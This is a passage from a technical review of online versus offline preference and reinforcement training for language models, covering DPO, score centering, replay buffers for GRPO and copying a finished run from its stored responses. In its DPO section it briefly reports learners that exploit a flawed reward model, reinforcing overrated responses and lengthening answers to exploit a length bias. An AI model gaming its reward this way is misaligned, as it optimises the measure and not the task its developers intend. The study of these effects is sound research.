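Online DPO beat offline DPO on every test. In mathematics, generating responses with a copy of the model up to 100 updates old worked about as well as using the current model. On the instruction tasks, training with *s* = 100 was too unstable. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered them all.

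As in the tandem tests, the gap between offline and online training doesn't measure exploration alone, because new responses also show the model's current mistakes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly says that online preference training can reveal errors that fixed pairs miss, although still limited by what the model itself produces.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the advantage. In the worst case, a method that learns preferences only from the starting model's responses needs on the order of *C*/ε² samples, where *C* measures how poorly those responses cover good ones and ε is the permitted error. On-policy DPO can improve its coverage as it learns, and with large enough batches it needs exponentially fewer additional samples to reach a small error.

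Online training did worse than offline training in *CroCo* (2026), where a separate reward model scored the responses. The paper attributes this to the online learner repeatedly finding and reinforcing responses that the reward model overrates, whereas offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to label the data. In a game, the true reward would correct the error, but a faulty reward model gives the same inflated score again. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model and saw responses grow longer as the learner exploited the reward model's bias toward length, but they allowed for length when choosing checkpoints. Their online models still did better than their offline ones, so using a separate reward model does not always make online training worse.

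A good score after offline training also doesn't guarantee a good starting point for online training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on existing examples. TopLogP scored highest of these methods before reinforcement learning but lowest after it.

### Learning from a slightly older model

Generating responses takes much of the computing time, so developers often have some processors generate responses while others update the model. The model may have changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. Some coding tasks take hours or even days, which gives the model more time to change.

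The generating and training programs can also give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical, for example because they round numbers differently. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such small differences can ruin a run. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the trained model *p* writes its own responses, the average update is zero, because its token probabilities always add up to 1. If a slightly different model *q* writes them, the average update is generally not zero. At any point in a response, it has two parts:

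$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\, s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s} + \text{Cov}_q(R, s)$$

*R* is the reward or advantage, *s* is the gradient of log *p* for the chosen token, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of *s* over tokens chosen by *q*. The covariance is the useful part because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call the other part drift. Drift moves the trained model towards the generating model if the expected advantage from the current point in the response is positive, and away from it if the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove drift, because the expected advantage is usually negative once a response contains a mistake.

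If the generating model were fixed, drift towards it would do little harm, because training would end once the two models matched. But in online training, the generating model regularly receives the trained model's new weights, so an error in one affects the other and can grow.

Score centering subtracts $\bar{s}$ from *s*, which cancels the drift. Calculating $\bar{s}$ exactly requires the generating model's probabilities for every possible token at each step. Storing them for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store the probabilities of only the 128 most likely tokens at each step and approximate the rest. In their tests, this approximation worked as well as the full calculation.

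Marek and Ryabinin trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters while running the generating copy at reduced numerical precision. With a mild reduction, training was stable without any correction. With the most severe reduction, score centering reached 30 per cent accuracy on the training problems, capped importance weights reached 12 per cent, and every other method ended below 5 per cent. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose generating copy was refreshed only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with importance weights. They deliberately made these mismatches severe to save computing time, so the size of the benefit in ordinary training is less certain.

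Score centering doesn't correct for how the older model would finish a response. Suppose a token begins a difficult proof that the current model can complete but the older one usually can't. The stored responses will make that token look bad, even though it is now a good choice. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty when the trained model's token probabilities move away from those of the model that generated the responses. Combined with limited importance weights, the penalty gave the best results on all six agent tasks tested. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, the average score was 14.3 per cent higher than with score centering alone.

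### Replay buffers with a short memory

Training can also reuse old responses on purpose. The oldest data in DQN's buffer come from a policy 250,000 updates old, whereas two recent replay methods for GRPO mostly use responses from the last ten or fewer training steps. Policy-gradient methods are more sensitive to the age of their data than Q-learning is, and a language model's behaviour can change quickly.

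Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual responses and delete them after ten steps. Each training batch keeps all its new responses and adds half as many old ones, drawn in proportion to the square root of the advantage's size, whether positive or negative. In the group of eight above, the correct response's advantage is seven times the size of a wrong one's, so the method replays it about 2.6 times as often as any one of the others.

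They tested age limits on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct and the percentage of problems with at least one correct response out of 8 or 16, depending on the test. Both percentages are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Age limit | Single responses correct | At least one correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 15.75 | 27.64 |
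| 1 step | 16.49 | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 16.58 | 32.35 |
| 60 steps | 15.28 | 26.66 |

These figures come from one training run per setting. In the main comparison, with three runs each, replay raised the first measure by 0.61 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 at 1.7 billion and 1.66 at 4 billion. The gain at 4 billion is the largest but least certain, because the replay runs at that size had a standard deviation of 2.25 points. A single run at 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

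How a batch combines new and old data also mattered. Two simpler replay methods drew the whole batch from a mixed pool of new and old responses, and at 4 billion parameters both did worse than GRPO without replay. The better method still doesn't fully correct for the age of its data, because it reuses the advantages calculated when the responses were new, and the model's chance of solving those problems may have changed since then.

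Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, limit how far the policy has moved instead of setting an age limit. They store whole groups of responses and measure the change in the probabilities of all the tokens in a group:

$$\text{Drift} = \text{average of } \left(\log \pi_{\text{now}} - \log \pi_{\text{then}}\right)^2$$

In mathematics, they replay a group only if this measure of policy change is at most 0.001, the value at which a typical token's probability has changed by about 3 per cent. The measure is separate from the drift term in Marek and Ryabinin's equation. Among the groups that pass, they prefer those with the most room for improvement, such as groups with correct responses to which the model still assigns a low probability. The buffer holds 512 groups, and the replayed groups were one to seven steps old.

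With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 35.3 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 33.6 per cent for GRPO without replay. Always replaying the most recent groups gave only 31.2 per cent, even though they were just one step old, so an age limit isn't enough to make replay useful. Generating 50 per cent more new responses gave 33.4 per cent, so more data doesn't explain the method's gain.

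Careful selection mattered less on search tasks, where it averaged 35.8 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for replaying the latest groups. But replay saved time, because the model didn't have to repeat its searches. A training step with replay took 166 seconds, while GRPO with 50 per cent more new responses took 197 seconds and scored 32.1 per cent.

### Replaying a complete training run

A lab that keeps every response from an online run can try to repeat the run without generating new ones. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The original run used MaxRL, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. At each of 1,000 steps, the model generated 4,096 responses to mathematics problems, about 4.1 million in total.

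The replayed model started from the same weights and was trained with the same update rule on the same responses and rewards, in the same order. This resembles Ostrovski's tandem test on Atari, except that here both models start out identical. They would stay identical if computers repeated every calculation exactly, but in practice small numerical differences make them diverge.

The replayed model's score on the MATH-500 test rose at first, then fell to almost zero by step 100. Per-token importance weights capped at 2 kept the model close to the original until about step 600, when its score dropped sharply and only partly recovered. Score centering also helped in a test on a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, but even with importance weights added, that model eventually fell behind the online run.

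### Why the baseline pushes the models apart

The explanation that Sheng and colleagues give starts with the replay update for a single prompt. Let π be the model that generated the responses at some step, and π̂ the replayed model. The reward *r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the probability that π answers correctly, which serves as the baseline. Leaving out the prompt's weight, the expected update is

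$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - p)\nabla \log \hat{\pi}(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) \nabla \log \hat{\pi}(y)\right] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \hat{\pi}(y)\right]$$

Only correct responses contribute to the first average, and they make up a share *p* of the data. If π⁺ is the distribution of π's correct responses, the update becomes

$$g = p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\left[\nabla \log \hat{\pi}(y)\right] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \hat{\pi}(y)\right]$$

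The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise:

$$\text{KL}(a \parallel b) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim a}\left[\log a(y) - \log b(y)\right]$$

If *b* is the replayed model, only the second logarithm depends on its weights. Each average in the update is therefore minus the gradient of a KL divergence, which gives

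$$g = p\,\nabla\left[-\text{KL}(\pi^+ \parallel \hat{\pi}) + \text{KL}(\pi \parallel \hat{\pi})\right]$$

The update moves π̂ in the direction that increases the expression in brackets. The first term pulls the replayed model towards the correct responses. The second term, which comes from the baseline, pushes it away from the model that generated the data. While the two models are identical, the second term has no effect because the KL divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. Once the models differ, the second term can increase the difference.

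The pull can partly or fully cancel the push, depending on where in a response the difference occurs. At any point, the pull is proportional to *V*, the probability that π will succeed from there, while the push is proportional to *p*, its probability of success from the beginning. Consider a token that has no effect on whether the answer is correct, to which π gives a probability of *b* and π̂ gives $\hat{b}$. If the network can adjust each token's score separately, the update changes π̂'s score for this token in proportion to

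$$(V - p)(b - \hat{b})$$

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and $\hat{b}$ is 0.30. After a mistake that lowers *V* to 0.1, the product is (−0.4) × (−0.05) = 0.02. The update makes the token even more likely, although the replayed model already chooses it too often. After a good start that raises *V* to 0.9, the product is −0.02, and the gap between $\hat{b}$ and *b* shrinks. Marek and Ryabinin describe the same drift in both cases.

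If a response is only one action long, *V* always equals *p*, and the two effects cancel. That may be why replaying the original updates worked well when Sheng and colleagues trained an image classifier, whose response is a single label. The classifier's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the online run's. That experiment also sampled 1,024 labels per image, so response length may not be the only reason.

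### Copying the responses instead

Sheng and colleagues then ignored the rewards and trained the model simply to make the stored responses more likely, whether they were correct or wrong. They call this maximum likelihood replay. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \hat{\pi}(y)\right] = \text{KL}(\pi \parallel \hat{\pi}) + \text{constant}$$

so training reduces the same divergence that the baseline term tends to increase. If the copy falls behind or moves away, the next batch pulls it back towards the original model.

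The copy followed the online learning curve closely when it made one update per batch in the original order. The table gives the gap between the two in percentage points, averaged over tests that allow 1 to 32 attempts per problem, and includes the gap for the starting model, without further training, for comparison. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles with its own training run, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

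| Test | Average gap during training: copy | Average gap during training: starting model | Final gap: all batches | Final gap: last batch only | Final gap: starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 | – | 5.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.6 | 49.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 71.9 |
| AIME25 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The logic puzzles provide the strongest evidence because the online model improved so much on them. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, the average gap of 1.1 points is almost half the starting model's gap, so the tracking there is less precise than the small number suggests. Copying also recovered the final performance of a 4-billion-parameter model on the three tests other than the puzzles, and of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO and with RLOO, another policy-gradient method.

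The order of the batches mattered. When Sheng and colleagues reversed it, the copy's score on MATH-500 rose from 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, which used responses from the end of the original run. The score then fell back to about 57 per cent as the responses got worse. A random order gave a result in between.

Since the copy comes to resemble the model that generated its latest data, the earlier data may be unnecessary. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training repeatedly on only the last batch brought the final score within 1 percentage point of the online model's on MATH-500, AIME25 and the logic puzzles. But for SmolLM2-360M on school mathematics problems, using only the last batch left a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the last five batches and 0.9 for the last 50. In a maze task, the success rate was 15.7 per cent with the last batch and 24.7 per cent with the last ten,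 close to the online model's 25.2 per cent.

### What cheap copying says about exploration

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of responses, rather than learning from it. Their results show that once a good model has written enough responses, another model can learn to match its scores from few examples. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the last batch is 0.1 per cent of the responses in the run. Copying that batch took 200 updates on mathematics and up to 500 on the puzzles, against 1,000 in the online run, so the reduction in updates is smaller than the reduction in responses.

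But "discovering a better distribution" includes more than exploration. The online model had to find correct responses and also use their rewards to change its behaviour, and the last batch contains the results of both. In the corridor, a learner that copies the last ten episodes of a successful agent will go right and score 8.1. We can't tell from that score whether the agent spent most of its training finding the right-hand exit or learning to prefer it.

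With enough data and a perfect fit, maximum likelihood replay reproduces the model that wrote the responses, including its mistakes. Copying therefore tests imitation and can't measure how well a learner uses rewards to improve on its data. Similarly, in the tandem experiments, a passive Atari agent did much better when it copied the active agent's outputs.

A more direct test of learning would be to train models with several algorithms on the same early responses and rewards, then compare how much each improves on the model that wrote those responses. Agarwal and colleagues did this for Atari with the first 20 million frames of each DQN run. For language models, the algorithms would first have to avoid the collapse that Sheng and colleagues found. Their language experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters on problems that a program could check, so the results might differ for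 larger models or for tasks without a clear correct answer.
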